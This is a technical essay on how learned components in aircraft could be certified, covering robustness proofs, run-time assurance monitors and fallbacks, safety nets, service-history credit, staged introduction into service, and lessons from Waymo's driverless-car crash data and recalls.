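The property is that the network gives the same answer throughout this region. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, ε is commonly between 1 and 8 steps.

Even this is hard to achieve. One problem set in the 2026 competition uses networks that researchers trained to make robustness easier to prove. On small colour photographs in ten categories, one network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, but the tool could prove robustness to changes of 2 steps for only 66.0%. For a similar network trained for changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Training for robustness to larger changes thus greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. Across six such networks, the tool failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 cases within 1,000 seconds each.

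Local robustness is useful evidence that slight sensor noise won't make a detection disappear, and it can support EASA's objective that a model behave stably. But many ordinary changes fall outside the region because they alter some pixels by more than 8 steps. If an aircraft moves by one pixel, a pixel at its edge may go from dark grey to bright sky, a change of more than 100 steps. Haze, glare and an insect on the windscreen also exceed the limit in many pixels. Robustness is also not enough without accuracy, because a network that never reported an aircraft would be perfectly robust.

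Each proof also covers only images close to one particular image. To argue that the camera is robust on most future images, the developer has to sample images and extrapolate from the results. The conclusion depends on whether the sample represents future flights, as in an ordinary test.

Engineers can define more meaningful changes to the input by setting limits on camera movement. In one competition set, tools must prove that an indoor robot's classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves slightly. Example movements are a hundredth of a millimetre and a four-thousandth of a degree, far less than a camera on an aircraft would vibrate.

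For the taxiing controller, researchers connected an image generator to the network, so that the inputs became the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The property is no longer stated in terms of pixels, so it is much closer to what a safety engineer wants to know. But it applies only to images that the generator can produce, and the developer would have to show that these match real ones, as with a simulator.

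### From the analysed model to the aircraft's computer

Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the computer rounds away the 1. Subtracting first gives the correct answer, 1. Rounding errors in a network are usually much smaller, but they can change an answer that is close to a limit.

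Some counterexamples break a property when one program runs the network but not when another does, and this affected the competition's rules. In 2026 the organisers specified the software for checking counterexamples. They classed results separately if the output met the conditions for a counterexample only within a tolerance of 0.0001. They acknowledge that this makes the decision repeatable but doesn't settle which answer is correct in exact arithmetic.

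For an aircraft, the safest approach is to analyse the converted model with a tool that accounts for rounding on the intended computer. If that isn't possible, the developer can prove a stricter property of the original model. For example, if the output must stay below 1.5 and the developer can show that conversion and rounding change it by at most 0.1, it is enough to prove that the original model's output stays below 1.4. Rerunning a test set on the aircraft's computer would not prove the 0.1 limit, because it covers only the inputs in that set.

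### What the camera's developer could prove

Zheng and colleagues recommend focusing formal reasoning on the parts of a system whose correct behaviour engineers can specify. The traffic-warning camera could use one network to find aircraft in the image and a much smaller one to decide whether to warn the pilot. The smaller network would receive the other aircraft's position in the image, its apparent width, and how quickly both are changing.

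The geometry of a collision suggests a property to prove about the smaller network. When an aircraft approaches at constant speed on a collision course, its apparent width is inversely proportional to the time left before impact. With 15 seconds left, the width is therefore growing by about one-fifteenth per second, while the aircraft's position in the image hardly changes. Engineers could try to prove that the network warns whenever the width grows at least that fast and the sideways drift is below a stated limit. They would widen the range of inputs covered to allow for errors in the measured width and position.

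Mathematical analysis would cover the collision courses missing from flight trials. Its results would hold only if the vision network found the other aircraft and measured it to within the assumed error, so the developer would still need flights to test whether the network does this.

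## Monitors and fallbacks that reduce what the model must be trusted for

When neither mathematical analysis nor testing gives enough confidence in a learned component, engineers can limit the effects of its failure. In run-time assurance, a monitor watches a less trusted component and switches control to a trusted fallback when the component or the aircraft crosses a limit. Much of the evidence then has to cover the monitor and the fallback, which engineers can often build without machine learning.

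The idea predates its use for neural networks. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it in *ASTM F3269* to the Simplex architecture of the late 1990s, in which a simple, well-assured controller protects a system from mistakes by a more capable one.

### How control passes to the fallback

Suppose a neural network steers a small uncrewed aircraft over a strip of farmland 500 metres wide, with houses on both sides. The aircraft must not fly over the houses. Run-time assurance would work as follows:

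1. The network sends steering commands. Nobody has assured it to aviation standards.
2. An input manager checks the data that the monitor and fallback will use, for example by comparing the satellite position with the aircraft's speed and heading.
3. The monitor compares the position with a trigger threshold, a line some distance inside the boundary.
4. If the aircraft crosses the threshold, the monitor selects a fallback, and a switch disconnects the network's commands.
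5. The fallback, here a conventional autopilot, turns the aircraft back.

The threshold must be far enough inside the boundary for the aircraft to turn before crossing it. If the aircraft flies straight at the boundary at 20 metres per second, and detecting the problem, switching and rolling into a turn take 1 second, it covers 20 metres before it starts to turn. At a bank angle of 30 degrees, it moves another 71 metres towards the boundary during the turn. The threshold must therefore be at least 91 metres inside the boundary, plus an allowance for errors in the measured position.

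If a wind of 10 metres per second blows towards the houses, the distance rises to about 165 metres. A fixed threshold at that distance on both sides would leave the network only the middle 170 metres of the strip. A threshold that moved with the measured wind would give the network more space, but would make the monitor more complicated and dependent on the wind measurement.

The monitor may return control to the network once the aircraft is back in a safe position. If it does so as soon as the aircraft crosses the threshold, control may pass rapidly back and forth, so the aircraft should be well inside the safe region before the network takes over again.

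### ASTM F3269 and its status

The main aviation practice for run-time assurance is F3269, from the standards body ASTM International. It was first published in 2017, and ASTM lists the second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), as active. It was written with uncrewed aircraft in mind, with the expectation that it would also suit some functions on crewed aircraft.

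F3269 requires the monitor, switch and fallback to meet the assurance level that a safety assessment sets. If a wrong steering command could be catastrophic, for instance, Nagarajan and colleagues expect all three to meet Level A. Developers also have to check that, wherever the network operates, a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a fallback can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, they have to add it or keep the network from operating there.

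Run-time assurance has two advantages for a component without operating history. First, a developer can use a part whose maker can't show that it meets aviation standards, such as one with long service in cars. Second, the developer can improve the network after certification with few changes to the approval, whereas a retrained model would normally need new evidence. The second benefit depends on the kind of monitor, as the calculations below show.

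F3269 is an industry practice, so a developer still needs the authority's agreement to use it for a particular product. An FAA specialist contributed one of its examples, an autopilot that learns in flight and is backed up by a conventional fallback and then by the pilot. But the FAA still lists run-time assurance as a subject for research in its roadmap, published almost three years after F3269's second edition.

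### What a monitor can check

The farmland monitor doesn't need to know anything about the network, because it only watches the aircraft's position. Other monitors check the network's output, its surroundings or its input. For the traffic-warning camera, they might do the following:

| What the monitor checks | Example | Failure it would overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Output against physical limits | Reject a detection that implies traffic flying at 2,000 knots | An aircraft that the network never reports |
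| Conditions against the operational design domain | Switch the camera off when the sun is less than 10° above the horizon | Any mistake in permitted conditions |
| Input against the training data | Flag images blurred by vibration | A mistake on an ordinary-looking image |

Physical limits are easy to justify and program, but they help mainly with false warnings, because when the network overlooks an aircraft there is no output to check.

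Checking the domain requires measuring each condition. The camera's computer can calculate the sun's height from the time and position, but visibility is much harder to measure in flight. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) designed a monitor of this kind for a self-parking car. They used a fault tree to find conditions that could stop the car from detecting a pedestrian, such as fog, heavy rain and poor light. In operation, the monitor feeds measurements of these conditions into a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, which estimates how likely the detector is to work and how uncertain that estimate is.

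They also used simulation results to refine the limits of the domain automatically. One resulting rule excludes speeds above about 44 kilometres per hour, while another permits speeds above 57 in the same light and fog if rain stays below 1.8 centimetres per hour. The published rules therefore conflict, and experts would need to review such limits before a monitor used them.

A network can also fail on inputs inside its domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's domain, but the detector may also fail on a rare European sign, which is inside the domain, because the training data included too few examples. It may also have failed to learn another sign despite adequate data because of how its developers trained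 it.

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike those in the training data. It could flag the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one, but it is unlikely to flag a sign that appears often in the training set. Some detectors compare the input with training examples, while others use the network's own estimate of its uncertainty. That estimate is a weak safeguard alone. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering work, cites evidence that uncertainty estimates become less reliable as conditions depart from those in training, which is when their reliability matters most. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend that the decision to switch also draw on test results and proofs from before service. Their approach can use high uncertainty to justify taking control away from the network without treating low uncertainty as a guarantee that the network is right.

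A detection rate for unfamiliar inputs also depends on which inputs the testers choose. A detector may catch nearly every night image but very few images with thin haze. Engineers can make it more sensitive, but it will then give more false alarms.

Even a low false-alarm rate can be a serious problem. Suppose a detector checks the traffic-warning camera's images once a minute, catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and gives a false alarm on 1% of ordinary ones. If an unfamiliar input occurs once per 100 flight hours, the pilot gets about 60 false alarms for every real one. If each alarm switches the camera off for a minute, the camera is off during about 1 encounter in 100. That would use up the camera's whole allowance for misses, unless the authority gave credit for the pilot knowing the camera was off and looking out more carefully.

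### Safety nets

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues published the first systematic study of safety nets, which check for specific inputs that the network is known to get wrong. A safety net is a list of these inputs with the correct answers. It suits a network that replaces a lookup table, as in ACAS Xu, for which other researchers introduced the idea in 2021. Engineers build and use it in this way:

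1. Train the network on every entry in the table.
2. Run the trained network on every entry again, and store each one it gets wrong with the table's answer.
3. In flight, round the current situation to the nearest entry. If that entry is on the stored list, use the stored answer. Otherwise, use the network's answer.

The network is deliberately trained and tested on the same data, which is normally a mistake, because it has to memorise a finite table and will never receive an input that isn't in it. The list corrects all the network's errors, so a poor network is still usable but needs a longer list.

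The researchers tested the method on two simplified collision-avoidance systems, HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Entries on the stored list | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Total size, networks and list | 5 megabytes | 234 megabytes |

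Both would fit in a current flight management computer. The stored list takes up almost all of VCAS's memory, and the researchers estimate that a more compact format would reduce the total to about 20 megabytes. Speed is not a problem either, since each answer took less than 50 microseconds on average on a desktop processor and ACAS X updates its advice about once a second.

With the list, both systems agree with their tables at every entry. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets EASA's objective on generalisation more strongly than a statistical bound could, because the gap on the table's entries is exactly zero.

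The guarantee does not cover whether rounding is safe. The HCAS table has 41 values for each angle, or one every 9 degrees if they are evenly spaced. The system would then treat an aircraft 4 degrees to the right as if it were straight ahead. The original systems interpolate between entries, so the safety net can give different advice from the system it replaces. The safety net also reproduces any mistake in the table.

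The tests covered only a small part of the real problem. HCAS assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, but the standards allow a wide range of speeds. Christensen and colleagues estimate that, at a similar spacing, each part of a full ACAS Xu table would have about 1.2 billion entries, compared with 54,000 in HCAS, so a full safety net would be much larger.

The method can't work for the traffic-warning camera, which has no table to replace, and nobody could build one. Even the runway-alignment network, whose images are reduced to 128 pixels with 256 brightness levels, has more than 10³⁰⁸ possible inputs. The method also wouldn't suit a system that keeps learning in service, since each change to the network could introduce errors that aren't on the list.

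### Measuring what a monitor catches

Without a complete table, the developer has to estimate the proportion of failures that the monitor catches. If a component fails at a rate λ per hour and the monitor catches a proportion c of its failures, the rate of undetected failures is

λ × (1 − c)

If a component is wrong once in 1,000 hours and a monitor catches 99% of its errors, one error goes undetected every 100,000 hours. This rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is the limit for a major failure condition.

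To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches 99% of errors, the developer needs 299 representative failures, all of them caught. If the component fails once per 1,000 hours, collecting them takes about 299,000 hours. Running the component and monitor together for 300,000 hours without an undetected error would directly demonstrate a rate of at most 10⁻⁵ undetected errors per hour, with the same confidence. Measuring the monitor on naturally occurring failures therefore saves no testing time. This holds at any failure rate, because a better component takes longer to produce the failures needed to test its monitor.

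To reduce testing, the developer has to obtain failures faster or show the monitor's coverage another way. The developer could use a simulator, fly in especially difficult conditions or replay failures of earlier versions, but these failures may not be representative. For example, covering part of the lens with tape can produce any number of failures, but the monitor may recognise tape much more easily than a thin film of oil.

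Monitors based on physical limits are much easier to verify. The aircraft has to cross the threshold before it reaches the houses, whatever makes the network steer towards them. Engineers can analyse that geometry and test the monitor's code by conventional methods, without collecting hundreds of the network's failures.

The difference also matters when the developer retrains the network. In 100,000 hours, the component above makes about 100 errors, and the monitor misses one. Suppose retraining removes 90 of the errors that the monitor used to catch. The monitor still misses one of the remaining 10, so its detection rate falls from 99% to 90%. A developer who kept using the 99% figure would claim one undetected error per million hours, but the true rate would still be one per 100,000. The farmland monitor doesn't have this problem, because its coverage doesn't depend on why the network made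 a mistake.

### Shared causes

The calculation also goes wrong if whatever makes the component fail disables the monitor too. Let β be the proportion of component failures for which this happens, and let c be the proportion of the others that the monitor catches. The undetected rate becomes

λ × [β + (1 − β)(1 − c)]

If the model fails once in 1,000 hours (λ), 5% of those failures also defeat the monitor (β), and the monitor catches 99% of the rest (c), there is one undetected error in about 17,000 hours. If no failures defeated both, there would be one in 100,000 hours. Improving the monitor to catch all of the remaining 95% would raise the interval only from 17,000 to 20,000 hours.

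A dirty windscreen can make the traffic-warning network and its monitor fail together if both use the same camera images. Shared training data is a less obvious common cause. Suppose the labellers overlooked white gliders. The network learns to ignore them, and a monitor trained on the same images to detect unfamiliar inputs classifies them as familiar. Both components work as built, but the pilot gets no traffic warning from the network and no alarm from the monitor.

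A second copy of the same monitor would make the same mistake. *GURU* cites operating experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern about failures with a shared cause was software faults common to all identical copies. The plants' usual defence is to use different designs. Different designs can still fail together, as separately written programs can, so it is better to use a different source of information as well. A dirty windscreen or the camera's training data would not affect the traffic receiver from the silent-running flights, so the receiver could reveal many of the camera's misses, though not those involving gliders without transponders.

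### The FAA's questions about fallbacks

In its roadmap, the FAA asks but does not answer three questions about run-time assurance. Did engineers design the monitor's model correctly? If the fallback can guarantee safe performance, why isn't it the primary system? And how confident can anyone be in that guarantee?

The usual reason not to use the fallback all the time is that it is safe but less useful. Nagarajan and colleagues accept a fallback that performs worse than the component it replaces, as long as it is safe wherever that component operates. One of their examples is a German cargo drone whose fallback ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, so that it can't fly over populated land. This fallback couldn't serve as the primary system because it can't deliver cargo.

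The answer is different for safety nets, where engineers use the network only because the full table, which would be at least as good, doesn't fit in the aircraft's memory. Without a reason like this, the FAA's question becomes a strong objection. If a conventional fallback can do the whole job well enough, the developer should use it and leave out the network.

A simple monitor is easier to check for correct design, because engineers can trace its requirements to code and test them in the usual way. This doesn't prevent mistakes in the requirements themselves, such as setting the farmland threshold at 91 metres without allowing for wind. If the monitor is a trained network, it brings back the problems that run-time assurance was supposed to avoid.

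Confidence in the fallback can come from conventional assurance and, for an existing autopilot, from years of service. But that record mostly covers normal flight, while a fallback has to take over just after another component has gone wrong, perhaps with the aircraft in a steep bank and close to a boundary. The developer therefore has to test takeovers from the worst situations that the monitor allows.

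Unnecessary takeovers also add risk, because the fallback can fail. If it fails in 1 takeover in 1,000 and false alarms cause a takeover every 10 hours, false alarms alone lead to a failure every 10,000 hours on average. That is ten times as often as the undetected errors in the earlier example, so a more sensitive monitor could make the aircraft less safe by raising more false alarms.

Some functions have no suitable fallback. A network that steers an aircraft along the runway after touchdown can't just stop working at high speed. An existing autopilot can keep the aircraft on the centreline at airports with suitable radio guidance, but the network is little needed there. It would be most useful at airports without that guidance, where the developer would have to find another trusted way to steer before run-time assurance could help.

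## Gaining operating experience in stages and taking credit for it

An existing autopilot makes a good fallback partly because it has been in service for years. A new trained component has no such record, and its developer has to build one without exposing passengers to an unmeasured risk. Safety standards set conditions for counting past service as evidence. The developer should study these conditions before the first flight, because hours flown without the right records can't count as evidence later.

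### When past service counts

Under DO-178C, an applicant can offer product service history in place of some of the usual evidence. The applicant proposes how much credit to claim and must convince the authority that the record gives equivalent assurance. Applicants usually do this to fill gaps in the evidence for software they bought or inherited from an older project. IEC 61508 and the main standard for electronic safety systems in road vehicles, ISO 26262, contain a similar provision called "proven in use".

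The wording differs, but the conditions are much the same in all three standards. Retraining breaks some of them and leaves others alone:

| Condition | Question for the traffic-warning camera | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Same version | Did every aircraft carry the same network? | Broken, because the weights are new |
| Similar use | Did the camera only warn the pilot, under the same 15-second rule? | Still met if its job is the same |
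| Similar environment | Did the flights include the same light, weather and traffic? | Still met, unless the new version is for wider conditions |
| Enough exposure | How many relevant encounters did the camera meet? | Broken, because the new version has met none |
| Reliable failure reports | Would somebody have noticed a miss? | The reporting system still works, but its results describe the old version |

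Conventional software changes too, and the standards allow for it. If programmers correct one routine, they can work out which functions use it and keep the service record for the rest. Retraining may change every weight in a network, so engineers can't confine the change to one part of the camera's behaviour.

IEC 61508 also requires an element's functionality to be clearly restricted and specified before the element can count as proven in use. A pressure switch easily meets this condition, but a vision system would struggle to, even without retraining, because nobody can fully specify which arrangements of pixels it should recognise as an aircraft.

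The zero-failure formula determines how much exposure is needed. An annex to IEC 61508 lists the hours required for each safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. ISO 26262 uses automotive levels (ASIL), from A to D, and accepts lower confidence than IEC 61508 does.

| Level | Highest permitted failure rate per hour | Confidence | Hours needed, no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 95% | 300,000 |
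| IEC 61508, SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 95% | 300 million |
| ISO 26262, ASIL A | 10⁻⁷ | 70% | 12 million |
| ISO 26262, ASIL D | 10⁻⁹ | 70% | 1.2 billion |

A million cars, each driven for 400 hours a year, would accumulate the hours needed for ASIL D in three years. A thousand airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 400 years to reach the same total. Car makers can therefore make service claims that are impractical in aviation, provided that they hear about the failures. They are unlikely to hear about the failures of a driver-assistance feature if drivers correct its mistakes without reporting them.

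### A staged route into service

The FAA addresses the lack of a service record by having developers start where failures do the least harm. Its safety continuum runs from research flights and drones, where society accepts more risk, to scheduled passenger service. Developers can try a component in an experimental aircraft without the assurance that an airliner would need. The FAA also warns against asking for too much evidence at the lower levels, since the cost could stop developers from gaining experience that would inform the higher ones.

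Developers can gain operating experience first on experimental aircraft and small drones, then with functions that only advise a pilot, and then with functions whose failure would be more serious. Daedalean (2022) planned its products this way, starting with a Level C aid for private pilots and working up to autonomous flight control at Level A.

The FAA roadmap does not specify when a component may move up a stage or has to move back, so the developer would have to propose criteria. For the traffic-warning camera, they might look like this:

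| Stage | Move up when | Move back when |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental aircraft with test crews | The camera handles 299 arranged encounters in haze and 299 in clear air without a miss | Engineers cannot explain a failure |
| Advice to pilots in 100 light aircraft | A year's misses and false warnings match the rates predicted beforehand | The fleet records 8 misses in a year or 40 false warnings in a month |
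| Automatic avoidance when the pilot does not respond | | Any manoeuvre brings two aircraft closer together |

The limit of eight misses is based on the size of the fleet. A hundred aircraft each flying 300 hours a year will have about 300 relevant encounters, so a camera that just meets its target of 1 miss in 100 will miss about three. It would miss eight or more by chance in about 1% of years. The developer and the authority should agree on such limits in advance, because a company with a hundred paying customers will be tempted to explain away the eighth miss.

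A year of good performance in an advisory role would not be enough to justify automatic avoidance, which needs a new safety assessment and stricter targets, probably above Level C. Drone flights can teach the developer a lot about the method, but they add little to the record of the version in a light aircraft, because a camera on a small drone vibrates differently and films traffic from other heights.

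### The traffic-detection system that EASA expected to certify

PilotEye, which uses Daedalean's network to warn private pilots of traffic, closely resembles the invented camera. According to Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes*, the American avionics maker Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for permission to install it in existing aircraft, and EASA was reviewing it at the same time. Daedalean first planned to launch it in 2023. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, later gave early 2025 as the expected certification date, and AIN (2025) gave the end of 2025.

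EASA's forecast was similar. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, as saying that the agency might certify an AI traffic-detection system early in 2026. He did not name the applicant there, but the likely candidates are PilotEye and Daedalean's similar product for helicopters, Ailumina Vista. Neither the authorities nor the companies appear to have announced a certificate by the end of November 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, which reviewed EASA's AI work in September, mentions no certified traffic detector. An unannounced approval is possible, but a company would normally announce an aviation first.

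There is little public evidence. Both products aim for Level C, and by June 2025 the authorities had finished two of their four audits. If the audits followed the usual order, those of verification and of the finished product were still to come. In a listing on Sourcehere, a vendor claims that Ailumina Vista has undergone extensive simulation and over 1,200 hours of flight tests, and that its model does not learn in flight.

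Even if those 1,200 hours passed without a failure, they would show only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 400 hours. At one relevant encounter per 100 hours, ordinary flying would have produced about a dozen encounters in that time. Any approval would therefore have to rest mainly on arranged encounters, recorded images and the development process. EASA intended to continue assessing safety in service after approval, so most of the operating history would accumulate after certification.

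### Whether harmless experience says anything about dangerous functions

A sceptic could object that years of advising pilots are weak evidence about a system that steers, and the arithmetic supports the objection. Completing 300,000 hours without a failure is enough to support the target for a major failure condition. A component that fails on average once in a million hours has a 74% chance of doing so, yet it is ten times too unreliable for a hazardous failure condition. A clean record at one level therefore can't show whether a component is good enough for the next.

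The consequences of a failure also change. If the traffic-warning camera gives one false warning per 100 hours, the fleet's pilots look up needlessly about 300 times a year. With automatic avoidance, the same errors could cause 300 unnecessary turns, some towards other aircraft.

The objection is weaker for the network's image processing. The network receives the same pixels whether a pilot or an autopilot uses its output, so a miss rate measured with a pilot carries over to the autopilot if the camera, aircraft and conditions stay the same. Measuring that rate requires the developer to record every miss, including those where the pilot saw the traffic and no incident followed.

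Early service also tests the developer's predictions. Suppose the developer expected misses only in haze, but half of them happen in clear air over snow. The test data and the list of conditions must then be inadequate, and the developer learns this while the camera is only giving advice. But if the predictions hold at 1 miss in 100, nobody yet knows whether the same method can predict a rate of one in a million. Low-criticality service is therefore much better for ruling out a method than for justifying its use at a higher level of criticality.

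### What 30,000 clean hours cover

Suppose the 100 light aircraft complete their combined 30,000 hours without a failure, but fly only 300 of those hours in winter. At 95% confidence, the record supports an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ failures per hour overall, but a weaker limit of 10⁻² per hour in winter.

The fleet had about 300 encounters, enough to support a miss rate of 1 in 100 overall, but only about three were in winter. Three encounters without a miss are consistent with a camera that misses up to 63% of winter traffic.

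Now an operator in northern Norway that does 40% of its flying in winter wants to buy the system. The worst case that fits the record is a camera that fails only in winter, at 10⁻² per hour. Although the aircraft and the network are identical and the clean record is genuine, this operator could suffer up to 4 failures per 1,000 hours, forty times the limit for the original fleet.

The original fleet would need 100 years to fly 30,000 winter hours, so the developer could instead station 20 aircraft in the north and fly each for 150 hours over one winter. Those 3,000 hours would support a limit of 10⁻³ per hour and include about 30 natural encounters. The camera's target requires 299 encounters, and a second aircraft flying planned passes could supply the rest. Until then, the operator could run the camera silently in winter and use its warnings for the rest of the year.

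The old record has some value in the new place. The summer encounters become relevant if the developer can show that the camera's misses depend on contrast and apparent size, and that both measures cover the same range in the two places. The argument fails if winter adds something that neither measure captures, such as ice on the windscreen.

### The record of driverless cars

Driverless taxis provide better evidence about the software than driver-assistance systems do, because nobody is at the wheel to correct its mistakes. Waymo reports over 270 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco area. According to its analysis, its cars had 841 (82%) fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death.

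Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* gives the second difference as 55 crashes. These figures imply about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The percentage is uncertain with so few events, but if the human figure is taken as exact, the reduction is between about 85% and 99%. That is strong evidence of an improvement if the human figure is right.

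Waymo produced that figure itself. Its researchers developed the method in papers such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), which covered 56.7 million miles. They use police reports from the areas where the cars operate, and they add 32% to the number of injury crashes because some go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction would still be more than 70%. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes other limits that Waymo acknowledges, including that these cities get almost no snow and that the comparison isn't adjusted for time of day.

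An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, supports the general result. It examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash descriptions and judged which crashes a human driver would probably have had to report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower.

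The average hides large differences between cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was slightly higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small. Some of this variation may come from differences between the human drivers in each city. Still, someone with only the Phoenix record would have overestimated the reduction in San Francisco.

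Even this mileage is still too low for Waymo to analyse fatal crashes separately, as Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles without a death would suggest.

### Conditions that the mileage missed

Waymo's recalls show that a system with a good average safety record can still have serious gaps. In April 2026 it recalled 3,791 vehicles because the software could let them slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that the problem came to light in severe weather in San Antonio, while Waymo was citing safety data from 170 million driverless miles. San Antonio is not among the five areas in the later safety analysis. The total mileage also doesn't show how many flooded fast roads the cars had encountered, which may have been very few.

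Freeways are a clearer case of moving to a new environment. Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. It told reporters that the expansion built on its millions of miles on city streets, according to FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*. But the crash comparison excludes freeways. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana as saying that on freeways "the edge cases are different", and an engineering director mentioned construction and police activity as examples.

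Both caused trouble within a year:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Waymo paused freeway rides after its cars entered construction zones |
| June | It recalled 3,871 vehicles over at least 13 such incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area |
| July | It resumed freeway rides |
| 5 and 6 November | Three cars entered a closed section near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police who were slowing the traffic |
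| 11 November | California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| Late November | Waymo recalled all 4,488 vehicles |

The dates of the pauses come from Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, and the details of the June recall come from Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). Rivers (2026) adds in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo counted eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. A separate recall, issued the same day as this one, concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

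Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the incidents in closed lanes, so the incidents would not have appeared in its injury statistics even if those had included freeways. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases. The crash record is still good evidence about crashes on ordinary streets, but it doesn't show how the cars behave at road closures.

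For that, an assessor would need to know how many closures the cars handled correctly. Thirteen failures in 100 closures would be very poor, while 13 in 100,000 might compare well with human drivers. Counting closures as demands would also have given Waymo a criterion for resuming in July. To show that its cars enter no more than 1 closure in 1,000, Waymo would have needed them to handle about 3,000 closures without a mistake, most of them probably with a safety driver or in simulation.

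California's ban is an example of moving back a stage. Waymo can still run its service on other roads, and the state will review the ban once the company provides evidence that its corrections work. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the latest incidents followed earlier corrections for the same problem. The state has not published a number of closures that the cars must pass, so Waymo could again return to freeways too early.

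### Watching the component in service

For the traffic-warning camera, the most useful data is the hardest to collect. A 12-megapixel camera taking ten images a second produces over 400 gigabytes an hour before compression, so the aircraft can't keep every image. It could store 30 seconds of images around each warning, but these would not include traffic the camera missed. The aircraft should also save images whenever its traffic receiver reports another aircraft nearby or the pilot presses the button to report one. A random sample of quiet flight is worth keeping to show ordinary conditions. Each recording needs the software version, the time and place, and anything known about the windscreen.

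Engineers can then look for drift, a gradual change that makes the component less suited to its surroundings. The model's weights stay fixed, so the change must come from outside the model. The lens may age, new types of aircraft may appear, or owners may start flying where haze is common. Comparing recent images with the training data may reveal such a change before any failure, although many changes in the images are harmless.

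The rate of false warnings is easy to monitor. If the camera gives one per 100 hours, the fleet's 2,500 hours a month should produce about 25. If that rate held steady, the fleet would reach the limit of 40 in a month by chance about once in 24 years. If the rate doubled, the fleet would have a more than 90% chance of reaching the limit within a month.

Misses are much harder to monitor. At 25 encounters a month and 1 miss per 100 encounters, the fleet records a miss every four months on average. If the miss rate doubled, engineers would need about three years of data to have a good chance of telling the increase from bad luck.

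Engineers can detect a change sooner by measuring something that worsens before the camera starts missing aircraft, such as the distance at which it first detects them. Suppose this distance averages 2 kilometres and typically varies by 300 metres between encounters. The average of a month's 25 encounters would vary by only about 60 metres, so a drop of 200 metres would stand out in a single month. Engineers should compare each month with the same month of the previous year so that they don't mistake a normal winter drop for a fault.

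In the FAA's scheme, this monitoring is part of the continuous operational safety programme that already covers the rest of the aircraft. The programme also deals with conditions that move outside the range the developer originally considered.

### How much evidence survives an update

The developer will want to use the recordings to improve the network but must assure every new version, which limits how often new versions can be issued.

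The old version's flight hours don't count toward the new version, but the developer can test the new version on images recorded during those flights. Suppose the fleet stored images from 300 encounters, and the retrained network misses none when run on all of them. That result supports a limit of 1 miss in 100 for the new version without another year of flying. The developer can run this test only if the aircraft stored the images as well as the hours and outcomes.

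Replay is limited because pilots can't respond to the new warnings. More importantly, the developer can't use the same encounter for both training and testing. If half the encounters go into training, the remaining 150 support a limit of only 1 in 50. The developer also has to divide the encounters at random, because they will be tempted to train on the old version's misses, which are the most instructive, and test on its successes, which are already known to be easy.

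Waymo's trouble with school buses shows why a new version needs its own evidence. American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing. Waymo's cars had stopped or slowed for buses and then driven on too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), dates the affected software from a release on 20 August 2025. The company had passed 100 million driverless miles in July, so most of its record came from earlier versions. But NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that NHTSA thought earlier incidents were likely given that mileage, so the August release may not have been the only cause.

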